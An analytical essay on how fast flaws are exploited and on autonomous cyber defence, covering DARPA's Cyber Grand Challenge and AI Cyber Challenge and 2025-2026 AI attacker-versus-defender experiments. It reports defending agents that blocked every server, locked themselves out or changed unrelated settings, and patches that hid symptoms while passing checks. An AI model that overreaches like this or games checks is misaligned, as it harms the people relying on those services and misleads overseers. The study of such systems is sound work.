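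The share of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication depends on which flaws are counted. The Clock's figure for 2025 is 54 per cent. VulnCheck, the research company that supplies most of the Clock's dates, found a share of only about 30 per cent, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* reports. VulnCheck counted 884 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in 2025, however old they were. The Clock counts only flaws with a 2025 identifier, which leaves out old flaws that attackers took years to use.

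### Negative averages and one-minute forecasts

By 23 July 2026, the Clock's mean had fallen to minus eight hours. A negative mean doesn't establish that attackers exploited most of the flaws before disclosure, although *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge* (Geenens, 2026) interprets it that way. If attackers exploit one flaw ten days before disclosure and two others four and a half days after it, the mean is also minus eight hours. In the Clock's separate count, attackers exploited more than 80 per cent of flaws on or before the day of disclosure, which is better evidence for Geenens's claim.

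Mandiant similarly estimates a mean time to exploit of minus seven days, and Kutscher concludes that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists. SafeBreach's infographic lists this estimate beside a mean of 28.5 days from another security company, Rapid7. The five-week gap suggests that the companies are counting different flaws or different events.

The forecasts are shakier still. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026) reports that the Clock predicts a time to exploit of one hour in 2027 and one minute eventually. An early version of the Zero Day Clock made its projections with an exponential curve:

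TTE(year) = a · e^(−b · (year − 2018))

TTE is the time to exploit, *a* is its value in 2018 and *b* determines how quickly it falls. A curve through the means for 2018 and 2025 in the table above reaches one minute in about 2045. Replacing the 2025 mean with the 2026 mean moves that date to 2037. The Clock uses a more sophisticated method to fit its curve, but the difference shows how much 44 cases from an unfinished year can change a forecast.

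A curve of this kind also never reaches zero, so it can't produce the negative mean that the Clock has already recorded. A good fit to old data doesn't guarantee a sensible forecast. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites a closely fitting curve on which the median reaches one day by 2028, but in the Clock's table the median was already half a day in 2024.

Tracking individual flaws gives better evidence of speed. Among flaws with public exploit code, 88 per cent of the exploitation that CrowdStrike observed in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the code's release. Two groups linked to China attacked within a day after a serious flaw in web software was disclosed. A group linked to Belarus was active within about 20 hours of a Linux flaw's disclosure in April.

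These intervals are also measured from different events, and not all the early activity was hostile. About 94 per cent of the activity CrowdStrike saw in the first day after the Linux disclosure was related to testing based on the public code. Still, an exposed system that has a flaw with public exploit code is likely to be attacked within days, and possibly within hours. CrowdStrike notes that this pattern is older than the latest AI models, though it expects them to shorten the interval further.

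### Why patches take weeks

Defenders are very slow by comparison, taking a median of 43 days to patch a known exploited flaw according to Verizon, longer than the year before. Qualys (2026), which contributed more than a billion repair records to Verizon's research and sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, says defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind. Part of the reason is that the median organisation had 16 flaws from CISA's list to patch in 2025, up from 11 in 2024.

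Approval itself can account for very little of those 43 days. A 20-minute sign-off is 0.03 per cent of the total, and a four-hour wait is 0.4 per cent. StackHawk, which sells security testing for software, puts the median time to test and deploy a fix at about 20 days. It describes vulnerability management as a system for deciding what to fix later, with quarterly patch cycles and 30-day deadlines for critical flaws.

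Suppose a company installs patches once a month and needs five days to test each one. A patch that passes its tests at a random point in the month waits an average of about 15 days for the next installation date, so testing and waiting take about 20 days in total. If the company installed patches every week, the average wait would be three and a half days and the total eight and a half. An agent could prepare the tests without permission to change live systems. Giving it permission to install patches would save almost no time if it still had to wait for the monthly date.

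Scheduling and approval delays can overlap. If a committee meets once a week to approve changes, the wait for the meeting is both. No published figures separate these delays, so the claim that testing and scheduling account for most of the delay rests on how organisations describe their procedures and on simple arithmetic. The claim is very likely right, but approval may account for a larger share in an organisation with a slow committee.

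Faster patching can't help while no patch exists. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could compare the dates of patching and exploitation for 366 flaws. Evidence of exploitation came first for 59, and evidence of a patch followed after a median of 7.6 days. Evidence of a patch came first for the other 307, but many of the exploitation dates for those flaws came from late catalogue listings, so the first attacks may have come before the patch.

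In the meantime, an owner can take the vulnerable service offline or block outside access to it. Either takes minutes, so a slow approval can matter. If someone publishes exploit code on a Friday evening and attacks begin on Saturday, a read-only agent can identify the exposed server at once, but the server may stay exposed until staff return on Monday. Whether the agent should be able to disconnect the server depends on what else the server does.

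## What DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge showed about defence without people

On 4 August 2016, seven computer systems in a Las Vegas hotel defended networked services for nine hours without human help. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran this contest, the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, to see whether software could find and repair flaws at machine speed. Each repair took a service offline for several minutes, so the teams had to program their systems to judge when a repair was worth the interruption. The final is still the cleanest early test of fully autonomous defence, because nobody could step in once it began and DARPA released detailed data on every round. However, the systems are long out of date, and none used a large language model.

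According to *A League of Extraordinary Machines* (Davidson, 2017), the competition started with 104 teams, 28 took part in a qualifying event in June 2015, and seven reached the final. The finalists ranged from the defence contractor Raytheon to a two-person team from the University of Idaho. First prize was $2 million.

### How the final worked

Each team entered a *cyber reasoning system*, a program that finds and repairs software flaws by itself and, in this contest, also attacks. DARPA gave every team 64 powerful servers and kept the servers physically disconnected from the outside world.

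According to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus*, the contest's archive, the final had 96 rounds and used 82 programs, each a small network service for a task such as transferring files. The organisers commissioned the programs for the contest and made sure each had at least one deliberate flaw. The programs were new to all the competing systems. Most rounds used about 15 programs, and each program stayed in play for at least 15 rounds.

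Each of the seven systems ran its own copies of the same programs. In any round, a system could repair its copies, attack its rivals' copies, or do neither. The organisers spent 270 seconds of each round running up to 1,050 tests on every service to check that it still worked. They mixed the rivals' attacks in with the tests, so a defending system had to tell hostile traffic from legitimate traffic. When a system submitted a repaired program, its rivals received a copy and could search it for remaining flaws.

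### The scoring rule

A system earned a score for each program in each round, and its final result was the sum of these scores:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and was the lower of two marks, one for how many of the tests the service passed and one for how much extra time, memory and storage it used. Up to 5 per cent of extra time or memory did not reduce the mark, but anything more did. Security was 2 if no rival successfully attacked the program in that round and 1 otherwise. Evaluation, which rewarded attacks, was 1 + n/6, where n is the number of the six rivals whose copies the system successfully attacked.

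The organisers multiplied the three terms so that a system couldn't win by excelling at only one. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018) points out that a program that does nothing is perfectly secure. ForAllSecure, which built the winning system, later wrote in *Mayhem Moves To Production With The Department Of Defense* that if uptime didn't matter, a defender could secure a computer by cutting its network cable.

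A system could earn up to 400 points per program each round. A system that left a program alone earned 200 points if nobody broke into it and 100 if somebody did. Installing a patch reduced the availability score to zero, so the system earned nothing from that program for one round.

### A patch that works and still loses points

Suppose a rival has an attack that will succeed against one service in each of the next ten rounds, and the defending system has no attack of its own. If the defender does not fix the flaw, it earns 100 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 100 points a round, or 1,000 in total.

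Suppose the defender installs a patch that blocks every attack but slows the service so much that availability falls to 0.5. The defender earns nothing in the first round and 100 × 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 100 in each of the other nine, for a total of 900, which is 100 points less than it would have earned without the patch. A patch that didn't slow the service would have earned 1,800. The break-even point is an availability of about 0.56.

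Patching a program before an attack could lower a team's score even if the patch was flawless. The downtime lost the team 200 points, and the patch saved 100 points for each round in which a rival would otherwise have broken in, so patching raised the score only if rivals would have succeeded in more than two rounds. A program could stay in play for 15 rounds or more, but Price and colleagues report that the finalists exploited only 20 of the 82 programs. At that rate, patching a randomly chosen program in advance raised the expected score only if an exploited program would have suffered successful attacks in more than eight rounds on average.

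### How the seven systems did

The final scores below come from *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), an account by the third-placed team. The rankings and the last column come from Davidson, who worked on Xandra. That column estimates how many points each system gained or lost through its defensive actions.

| System | Final score | Security | Attack | Availability | Net effect of defending |
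|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 6th | 6th | 1st | +8,372 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 1st | 4th | 2nd | +1,630 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 2nd | 1st | 5th | −12,146 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 3rd | 3rd | 4th | −10,429 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 4th | 2nd | 6th | −17,197 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 7th | 7th | 3rd | −10,659 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 5th | 5th | 7th | −24,690 |

Five of the seven systems would have scored higher if they had not defended themselves. Their patches saved points on programs that rivals attacked, but the systems lost more on programs that nobody attacked.

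Mayhem won despite coming sixth in both security and attack. Its maker, ForAllSecure, had programmed it to compare the benefits and drawbacks of each patch. Brumley (2018) explains in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that if a patch added more than about 5 per cent overhead, it could be better to keep running the original, flawed program unless someone seemed to be attacking it. Brumley runs ForAllSecure, but figures from a rival team, Shellphish, support his account. Shellphish counted only 10 programs that Mayhem patched.

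Mayhem also broke down about halfway through and made its last successful attack in round 49. Team Shellphish describes a malfunction, and *the only winning move* (fuzzyll, 2016), which analysed the released data, attributes the breakdown to Mayhem taking too long to receive data. TechBeacon (2016) was almost certainly wrong when it speculated that the system had gone quiet because it calculated that acting was too risky.

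Mayhem's breakdown hardly mattered. In fuzzyll's round-by-round figures, Mayhem led Xandra by about 9,500 points after round 49. Over the remaining 46 rounds it scored 125,028 points, almost exactly what a passive system would have scored (125,300), and lost only about 1,500 points of its lead. Fuzzyll calculated that a system that did nothing all day would have scored 258,500 and come third, which was worth $750,000. Team Shellphish assumed that once an attack had worked on anyone, it would keep working on the passive system, and got a total of 255,678, which would also have come third. Both totals may be too high, because some attacks that failed against patched rivals would have succeeded against a system that never patched.

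Mayhem, the winner, was restrained in patching but not in attacking. It built its lead while it was working, and by round 49 it had exploited 10 different programs, more than any rival.

Xandra had the best defences. According to Nguyen-Tuong, Melski and colleagues, who built it, Xandra came first in security and second in availability, and used less power than any other system. Davidson reports that a rival got past its defences on only one program, in one round. Xandra still lost secrets from 14 programs over the day, so most of those losses presumably came before it had patched the programs. Its defensive actions gained 15,071 points on programs that rivals attacked, but lost 13,441 points on programs that nobody attacked. The corresponding figures for Mayhem were 8,849 and 477.

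### Patching too much

Mechanical Phish, Team Shellphish's system, finished third, although it exploited more programs than any other system and lost secrets from the fewest. The team had expected rivals to exploit about 70 per cent of the programs, so it set the system to patch almost all of them once, but the actual share was 24 per cent. The team estimates that it lost about 17,000 points to patching downtime alone, more than the gap between it and first place.

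The patches were also worse than the team had expected. In earlier tests, fewer than 2 per cent had broken a program or slowed it down unacceptably. In the final, the system patched 78 programs and had to withdraw the patches for 17 of them (22 per cent), ten because they broke the program and seven because they made it too slow.

Afterwards, the team calculated how the same system would have done with other strategies, as Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanical Phish*, report:

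| Strategy | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch nearly everything (what it did) | 254,452 | Third |
| Never patch, but keep attacking | 267,065 | Second |
| Patch a program only after finding and using an attack on it | 271,506 | First |

The best of the three strategies assumed that if Mechanical Phish could exploit a program, its rivals probably could too, so that program was worth protecting. The calculation can't account for how rivals would have reacted, and the team admits that choosing a strategy is easy in hindsight. Still, the best strategy included patching, and the team's mistake was to patch programs without evidence that they were in danger.

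Patching only after a rival had broken in would have been better still, but that required detecting the break-in, which Team Shellphish found very difficult. A system could detect when its services crashed, but a crash didn't reliably indicate a successful attack. Attackers, by contrast, received the result of each attempt and could try up to ten times a round against each service without penalty.

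These rules closely match the two premises of Chismon's argument, that attackers get clearer signals of success and that they lose little when they fail. The contest can't confirm the premises, because the organisers wrote them into the rules. But it shows that, under those conditions, a defender has good reason for restraint even when no person is involved and nobody has to answer to a board.

### Damage the systems did to themselves

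Rubeus, Raytheon's system, started well, scoring 3,103 points in round 17, more than any rival except Mayhem. Ten rounds later it scored 744, when a passive system would have scored 2,800. According to TechBeacon, Rubeus fell to fourth place because a patch damaged the performance of the services it was meant to protect. If Rubeus had matched a passive system in rounds 26 to 29, it would have finished third with about 258,000 points.

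Lunge Technology's *Scores as of this round* gives some idea of how this could happen. In one round, Rubeus replaced seven services at once with patched versions, nearly half of those normally in play, and changed the network filters on five of them. Most teams avoided filters because they could slow down services other than the one they protected. The available data don't show how much of the damage came from the patches and how much from the filters.

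Some of it may also have come from the way the organisers measured performance. Team Shellphish found that one service could affect the measurements of others, and heard from the makers of Rubeus and Galactica that they had the same problem. When Mechanical Phish patched one program in round 39, for example, the measured performance of all its other patched programs dropped. The system treated this as evidence that every patch was bad and withdrew them all, which caused more downtime and exposed the flaws again. Its score fell from 2,792 points to 1,048 in a single round.

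The system had a sensible rule to undo any patch that harmed performance, but the rule did not allow for a shared cause. An engineer might have wondered why a dozen unrelated patches had all gone wrong at the same moment. Being able to reverse an action is therefore a weaker safeguard if an automated system also decides when to reverse it.

### Why a good repairer failed to qualify

A year earlier, the security company Trail of Bits had learned how much performance mattered. In the qualifying event, each system had 24 hours to work on 131 unfamiliar programs. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) reports that its system found flaws in 65 of them and repaired 94. It finished ninth, two places short of qualifying, while Shellphish's system qualified despite preventing crashes in only 49.

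Its patches made the programs too slow. The system checked nearly every use of memory that it couldn't prove safe, which stopped flaws it hadn't found but took a lot of processing. The median repaired program needed 76 per cent more processor time than the original. The qualifier's rules allowed 10 per cent overhead without penalty and gave no points once it reached 100 per cent. Of the 94 repaired programs, 30 had also lost some of their functions and eight no longer worked.

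A perfect repair was worth at least 2 points in the qualifier. Trail of Bits scored 21.36 in total, an average of about 0.23 points for each program it repaired.

Trail of Bits didn't know how much its patches slowed programs down, because DARPA had kept its measuring tools secret so that teams couldn't tailor their systems to them. In the company's own tests, even its worst patching method added only 33 per cent to processor time but 69 per cent to memory use, so its engineers saved memory at the expense of speed. The official figure for memory was only 28 per cent. By its own measurements, the company would have scored 106 and come second.

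Price and colleagues later conceded that this secrecy had caused some teams to misjudge performance. But Trail of Bits also blames itself, because its patching system wasn't ready for either of the two practice events DARPA held with the official tools. A company that lets an agent patch software could make the same error if it measures whether the flaws are gone but doesn't look closely enough at how well the repaired services run.

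### Mayhem against people

The day after the final, Mayhem entered the Capture the Flag contest at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, against 14 of the world's best human teams. The DEF CON organisers had adopted the Cyber Grand Challenge's format so that a machine could take part. Mike Walker, who ran the Challenge for DARPA, predicted that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking" (DARPA, 2016).

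Mayhem came last, with 72,047 points. The winners, Carnegie Mellon University's team, PPP, scored 113,555. But the team just above Mayhem scored 73,368, less than 2 per cent more. The organisers, Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016), said that Mayhem had been ahead of human teams many times during the game.

Brumley, who also mentored PPP, calls Mayhem's performance at DEF CON competitive, while Davidson says human teams easily beat the systems. The scores alone aren't enough to tell who is right. A passive system would have done well in the Challenge, and DEF CON used the same format, so Mayhem probably earned many of its points just by keeping its services running.

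Brumley says people have intuition about where to look and can invent new types of attack, while machines are precise and can check huge numbers of possibilities. PPP's members once suspected a flaw in a line of code but couldn't work out how to exploit it. Mayhem could, because it could track far more of the program's possible states than a person can.

Shellphish had qualified for DEF CON separately and let Mechanical Phish play alongside its human members. The system observed how they used each program and started its own search from there. It found more than half of the vulnerabilities that the combined team discovered, including some that Shoshitaishvili and colleagues say it could not have found without human help. Shellphish finished tenth. This is modest evidence for combining people and machines, because nobody measured how the same team would have done without Mechanical Phish.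 The evidence is also about searching for flaws, where people gave the system ideas, which is very different from approving its actions.

### What carries over to real networks

After the final, Walker said that the contest had provided "clear proof of principle" for machine-speed defence, as DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) reports. That claim is fair for repairing code. The organisers had recreated some famous flaws, including the one that SQL Slammer exploited, and Davidson reports that systems found and patched such flaws in under five minutes, less time than the worm had needed to spread. In at least five of the 20 programs they exploited, the systems found flaws that nobody had planted, according to an organiser's message in Auto's *Re* (2017), a mailing-list thread.

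Speed was necessary but didn't determine who won. All seven systems worked far faster than people, and Mayhem differed from most of the others in how seldom it patched. This supports Chismon's advice to judge actions individually, but not his view that a person must judge them, since Mayhem made the comparison by itself.

How far the result applies outside the contest depends on how much damage a break-in does compared with time offline. Under the scoring rule, a team lost 100 points for a round with an intruder and 200 for a round offline, which made patching unattractive. For a company with valuable secrets, one successful theft could easily cost more than a day offline, so it would make sense to patch much more readily than Mayhem did. In the contest, an intruder who broke into one program also couldn't use it to reach another, so the systems never had to stop a breakout.

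The contest's networks were also much simpler than real ones. The programs ran on a special operating system with seven basic functions, compared with more than 300 in Linux, and they stored no data between sessions. Every team defended identical programs on identical servers, and knew that each program contained a flaw. No customers or staff depended on the services, so a team lost the same number of points for an outage whichever service it affected. No team could be sued for breaking anything. According to the US Department of War, Walker compared the systems to an early self-driving car that had won a DARPA race in the desert but couldn't handle traffic. DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source software, which removed some of these limitations.

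The contest included some deception, but little of it aimed to make a defender harm its own services. Rubeus planted decoy flaws that its rivals wasted attacks on, according to *CGC Wrapup Video* (2017), another mailing-list thread. Several teams hid back doors in their patches in case a rival copied the patches, but none did. Some systems sent attacks that had almost no chance of working, which gave defenders more traffic to examine. Nobody forged evidence of a break-in to trick a rival into taking a healthy service offline, though a real attacker might.

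The most important omission for the question of human approval is that no team had a person approving its system's patches. The scoring rule does allow a rough estimate of how such a team might have done. Assume that all patches are flawless, that rivals attack 20 of the 82 programs, and that approval takes about 20 minutes, or four rounds:

| Arrangement | Points lost to downtime | Points lost to attacks while waiting | Total lost |
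|---|---|---|---|
| System patches all 82 programs in advance | 16,400 | 0 | 16,400 |
| Person approves patches for the 20 attacked programs | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| System patches the 20 attacked programs at once | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |

On these assumptions, a slow human reviewer does better than a system that patches everything and much worse than one that patches only when necessary. The last two rows depend on knowing which programs are under attack, a judgement that Team Shellphish found very difficult to automate. If the selective system raised many false alarms, its advantage over the reviewer would shrink, provided the reviewer could recognise them. With 20 unnecessary patches it would lose 8,000 points, and with 40 it would lose as many as the reviewer.

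## What experiments since 2025 show when AI attacks and AI defends

DARPA's second contest for autonomous security systems, the AI Cyber Challenge, ended in August 2025. It used real open-source software instead of programs written specially for the contest, as in 2016, and teams could use large language models. But the systems did not attack one another, so the final tested repair rather than defence under attack. Two smaller experiments, published in October 2025 and April 2026, put AI attackers and AI defenders on the same machines.

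### Finding and repairing flaws in real software

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the final using the organisers' database and all seven finalists' code. Some of the researchers had a stake in the contest. Taesoo Kim belonged to the winning team, Team Atlanta, and several others work for Kudu Dynamics, which helped organise the contest.

The seven finalists came from a field of 42 teams. Their cyber reasoning systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, searching for flaws in software projects written in C and Java. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most written by hand so that a language model couldn't reproduce the answers from its training data. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

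A system had 12 hours to search a whole project, or six hours to check a recent change. It earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a patch. Both awards fell steadily to half their initial value by the deadline, so a correct patch submitted halfway through earned 4.5 points.

According to the DARPA results that Mayoral-Vilches cites in his July 2026 paper on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the teams together found 86 per cent of the planted flaws, which would be 54 of the 63. The breakdown by Zhang and colleagues implies that the teams patched 43, or 68 per cent. The systems also found 25 unplanted flaws and patched 12. Mayoral-Vilches gives an earlier count of 18 such flaws.

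He also cites a cost of about $152 per task. Team Atlanta spent about $103,000 in all (87 per cent of its computing budget and 59 per cent of its model budget), or nearly $2,000 for each of the 53 challenges. A "task" is evidently much smaller than a challenge, so $152 is not the cost of securing a program.

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. The main difference was that Team Atlanta's system kept running. Trail of Bits' system stopped producing results after the third of seven phases, and the system from Theori, which came third, stopped after the fourth. About half of the flaws could be found with a single basic technique, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied such techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. A company that leaves an agent to defend it overnight needs the same reliability.

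### Patches that pass every check

The organisers first checked that a patched program still compiled. They then ran it on their own inputs for triggering the flaw and on every such input the teams had found, and the patch had to block them all. Finally, they ran the project's functional tests to check that the program still worked.

A patch can pass the automatic checks and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI agents the 63 flaws, together with inputs that triggered them, and two reviewers examined the patches that passed. They rejected 20 of 53 patches (38 per cent) from one agent, Claude Code, and 26 of 57 (46 per cent) from the other. Some patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. One stopped an image library from crashing but gave pictures the wrong colours at the edges.

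Both agents ran on a model from February 2025, so current ones probably make fewer such mistakes. Most of the finalists' systems did better even then. Team Atlanta's patches were 84 per cent accurate and Trail of Bits' 79 per cent. Theori's were only 32 per cent accurate and Fuzzing Brain's 23 per cent, mainly because each team submitted bursts of invalid patches on one or two challenges. Shellphish, the team that had patched too much in 2016, reached 100 per cent. Its system tested each patched program with varied inputs for five minutes before submitting the patch, though Zhang and colleagues think the mix of flaws it patched also helped.

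The contest punished errors lightly. It multiplied a team's score on each challenge by

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team that was wrong half the time lost only about 6 per cent of its points. DARPA wanted to encourage experiments, and a software maintainer can reject a bad patch before releasing it. An agent that isolated the wrong machine half the time would do far more harm than that formula implies.

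### From source code to a live network

Code repair gives an agent a clear test of success that containment lacks. In the AI Cyber Challenge, systems also worked on copies of programs, so they could try a patch and start over if it failed, without affecting users. An agent that suspects an intruder on a laptop usually can't first test isolating the laptop on a copy of the company's systems. The intruder may also react to whatever the agent does, and may need only minutes to reach another machine.

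The systems also needed very little authority, since each one produced a patch and submitted it. An agent with read-only access could do the same for a company, which would then test and install the patch itself. The contest is good evidence that AI can find and repair flaws, but not that agents should be allowed to change live systems.

### Twenty-three contests of 15 minutes

In October 2025, researchers from the security company Alias Robotics and three universities published a paper that directly tested attack against defence. It has the same main title, *Cybersecurity AI*, as the paper distinguishing automation from autonomy.

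The researchers ran 23 contests on Hack The Box, a training site for hackers. In each 15-minute contest, two teams received identical Linux machines with unknown flaws. Each team had one Claude Sonnet 4 agent to defend its own machine and another to attack its opponent's. The defender had the administrator's password, while the attacker knew only the opposing machine's address.

With two teams per contest, there were 46 results for each role:

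| Outcome | Teams | Share | p-value against attackers' 28.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained initial access | 13 | 28.3% | |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 0.0193 |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% | 0.81 |
| Defender did both and kept the attacker out | 7 | 15.2% | 0.21 |

If attackers and defenders were equally likely to succeed, a gap at least this large would occur about 2% of the time (p = 0.0193), so chance is an unlikely explanation for the defenders' lead in patching. But 14 of the 25 successful defenders failed to keep their services fully available. Excluding them leaves 11 teams, two fewer than the number of successful attackers, and chance could easily produce that gap. Attackers got into the systems of four of those 11, leaving seven.

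Defenders often caused the outages themselves by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote logins. Of the 21 teams that patched nothing, 14 kept full availability, compared with 11 of the 25 that patched something. The difference could be chance, but it is in the direction expected if patching breaks things. In one contest, neither defender patched a flaw and neither attacker got in, yet one team earned 0 and the other 40 of the 200 points for availability.

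Availability also decided most of the contests that had a winner. Twelve of the 23 contests ended in draws. In 10 of the other 11, the teams had equal attack scores, and the team whose services stayed up more won. As in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a defender could lose more points through its own actions than through its opponent's attacks.

The study is relevant to whether restraint puts defenders at a disadvantage because every defender had full authority over its machine and needed no approval. That authority was enough to patch a flaw in about half of the cases, but not to do so safely. The study doesn't show that a read-only defender would have done better. In a 15-minute contest, a patch that took a person 20 minutes to approve would have come too late.

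The results are weaker evidence that attack and defence are equal. Mayoral-Vilches calls them "an equilibrium, not an attacker runaway", but a gap that isn't statistically significant may still be real. On the strictest measure, the attackers' true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 4 percentage points below the defenders' to 30 points above it. If the true rates were 28 per cent for attackers and 15 per cent for defenders, the researchers would have needed about 150 teams in each role to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

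The significant result is also less certain than its p-value implies. The two defenders in each contest worked on identical machines, and in more than two-thirds of the contests either both patched a flaw or neither did, so the 46 results contain less information than 46 independent ones would. The researchers argue that their statistical method was conservative, but their argument doesn't address this lack of independence.

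The strictest measure may also undercount successful defences. Attackers failed to get in 33 times out of 46, but most of those cases don't count as complete defence because the defender patched nothing or an outage occurred. An owner might be content with a machine that kept working and that nobody broke into, even if the agent found no flaw.

Two of the researchers worked at Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran all the agents, also called Cybersecurity AI. Their commercial interest gave them a reason to conclude that defenders should adopt such tools quickly, as the paper recommends, but no obvious reason to favour attack or defence, since both sides used the software. The agents weren't fully autonomous, because the researchers sometimes had to redirect them, and Claude Sonnet 4 is now far behind the best models.

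### Defenders that harden and respond in real time

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave defenders whole networks to protect and more time to do it. Most of these researchers also work for Alias Robotics, and the others work for CYBER RANGES, which sells simulated networks for training. The attacker always ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender ran on either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers. The defender could block connections, stop programs, change passwords and isolate machines without approval.

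In the two smaller exercises, the attacker had an hour to collect flags, markers that prove it has reached a machine. The table's results for those exercises come from defenders with access to every machine. In the two larger exercises, the measure was the number of machines the attacker fully controlled.

| Network | No defender | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
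| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Technology company | 11 of 13 machines in 4 h 11 min | 6 of 13 in 12 h 9 min | 11 of 13 in 4 h 45 min |
| Healthcare provider and government agency | 16 machines in about 48 h | 0 of 15 in 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 in 4 h 39 min |

The perfect result on 30 machines cost as little as $1.31 in model usage. But the defending agents achieved it by blocking connections so broadly that every server became unreachable. The experiment didn't measure availability, but under the Cyber Grand Challenge's rules an unreachable service would have scored zero.

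Guarding a single machine did little to stop the attacker. On the 30-machine network, the attacker collected 18 to 21 flags, compared with 20 when there was no defender. In one of these runs, the defender locked itself out of the server it was guarding.

The results from the technology company are better evidence that an active defender can help. With Claude Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker took almost three times as long and controlled about half as many machines, but it still won. The defender had changed the company's user passwords but left the default passwords on its own monitoring tools. With alias2-mini defending, the attacker did as well as it had with no defender, and after four hours the defender changed a login setting and permanently locked itself out.

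In the exercise with a healthcare provider, the defending agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, had a 30-minute head start, which it used to remove existing malware and tighten the firewalls. It noticed the attacker 32 minutes after the attack began and finished blocking it 16 minutes later. That total of 48 minutes is longer than the 29-minute average breakout time that CrowdStrike reported for 2025, even though the agent didn't wait for human approval. The attacker still hadn't taken over any machines, so the earlier hardening had given the defender time. Waiting 20 minutes for approval might have made no difference here, and a person could have approved the hardening before the attack started.

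The same exercise with alias2-mini as the defender is even clearer evidence for prevention. The defender put its blocking rules on its own computer instead of the firewalls and never detected the attacker. The attacker still made no progress because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts.

The comparison with the undefended network also overstates how much the defenders helped, because the attacker had more time on that network. It needed five sessions and about 48 hours to take 16 machines, while the defended runs lasted less than seven hours. In its first undefended session, which lasted 4 hours and 10 minutes, it took only three machines. Losing no machines is still better than losing three, but each defended result comes from a single run.

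Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise the experiment as cutting attackers' success to between 0 and 55 per cent, but their tables include higher attacker success rates, such as 21 of 30 flags (70 per cent) and 11 of 13 machines (85 per cent). They also say that alias2-mini detected the attacker at the technology company ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6, but by the times they give, about 20 minutes and about two hours, it was about six times faster. They acknowledge that the attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, so real intruders may be harder to detect.

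In his paper on the Cyber Resilience Act, Mayoral-Vilches uses these results to argue that products need continuous defence by AI agents. He also reports tests on two robots protected by an Alias Robotics product, which combines an AI defender with ordinary firewalls and other safeguards. With the product in place, an attacking agent achieved 14 per cent of its objectives on a humanoid robot, down from 79 per cent, and 8 per cent on a robotic lawn mower, down from 75 per cent. The tests can't show how much of the drop came from the AI and how much from the firewalls and other safeguards. The defender also stopped the mower, which is sensible for a machine with blades but would be harmful for a hospital server. Mayoral-Vilches says that continuous defence does not mean "unattended trust", and he still wants people to supervise such agents.

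### How much autonomy researchers build in

Researchers generally give attacking agents more freedom than defending ones. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, classified 47 offensive and 35 defensive systems from the research literature by the authority their designers had given them:

| Level | What the system may do | Offensive | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
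| 0 | Recommend only | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | Assist a human operator | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | Carry out parts of the work, with approval at critical points | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | Plan and act from start to finish with little or no human involvement | 39 | 5 |

Shahriar and colleagues found a human checkpoint in 86 per cent of the defensive systems and 17 per cent of the offensive ones, counting every system below level 3 as having one. Only 14 per cent of the defensive systems were limited to recommendations. Darktrace's survey of security professionals gave a similar figure of 13 per cent, although it covered tools in use rather than research designs.

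These figures describe what designers chose, not which choice works better. A researcher who tests an attacking agent on a practice network has little reason to add an approval step, because a mistake there harms nobody. A criminal who uses similar software may still want to choose the targets and check the results, as the operators in the 2025 spying campaign did. The survey doesn't compare how well defensive systems at different levels stop attacks, so the 86 per cent isn't evidence that human checkpoints put defenders at a disadvantage.

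Shahriar and colleagues attribute the checkpoints to a deliberate concern for safety and accountability rather than a lack of capability. The 15-minute contests suggest that capability was also a problem, at least with the models of 2025. The survey also found little research on incident response, the step where permission matters most. Only six of the papers on applications covered it, compared with 52 on finding vulnerabilities and 50 on exploiting them.

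### The comparison these studies leave out

None of these studies tests read-only, approval-based and autonomous defenders against the same attacker. *COHORT* (2026), a paper on testing defences by replaying attacks, notes that defensive agents mostly run in abstract simulators or follow reactive playbooks. A useful comparison would need a realistic network with people, or at least simulated people, trying to work on it.

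The researchers would have to change only the defender's authority and hold nearly everything else constant. Each defender would have the same model, monitoring tools, knowledge of the network and head start. The attacker would have the same model, budget, time limit and starting point in every run. The defender could be read-only, act after approval, act while a person watches, or act alone. A fifth version could combine a read-only agent with a simple rule that isolates machines when the evidence is clear.

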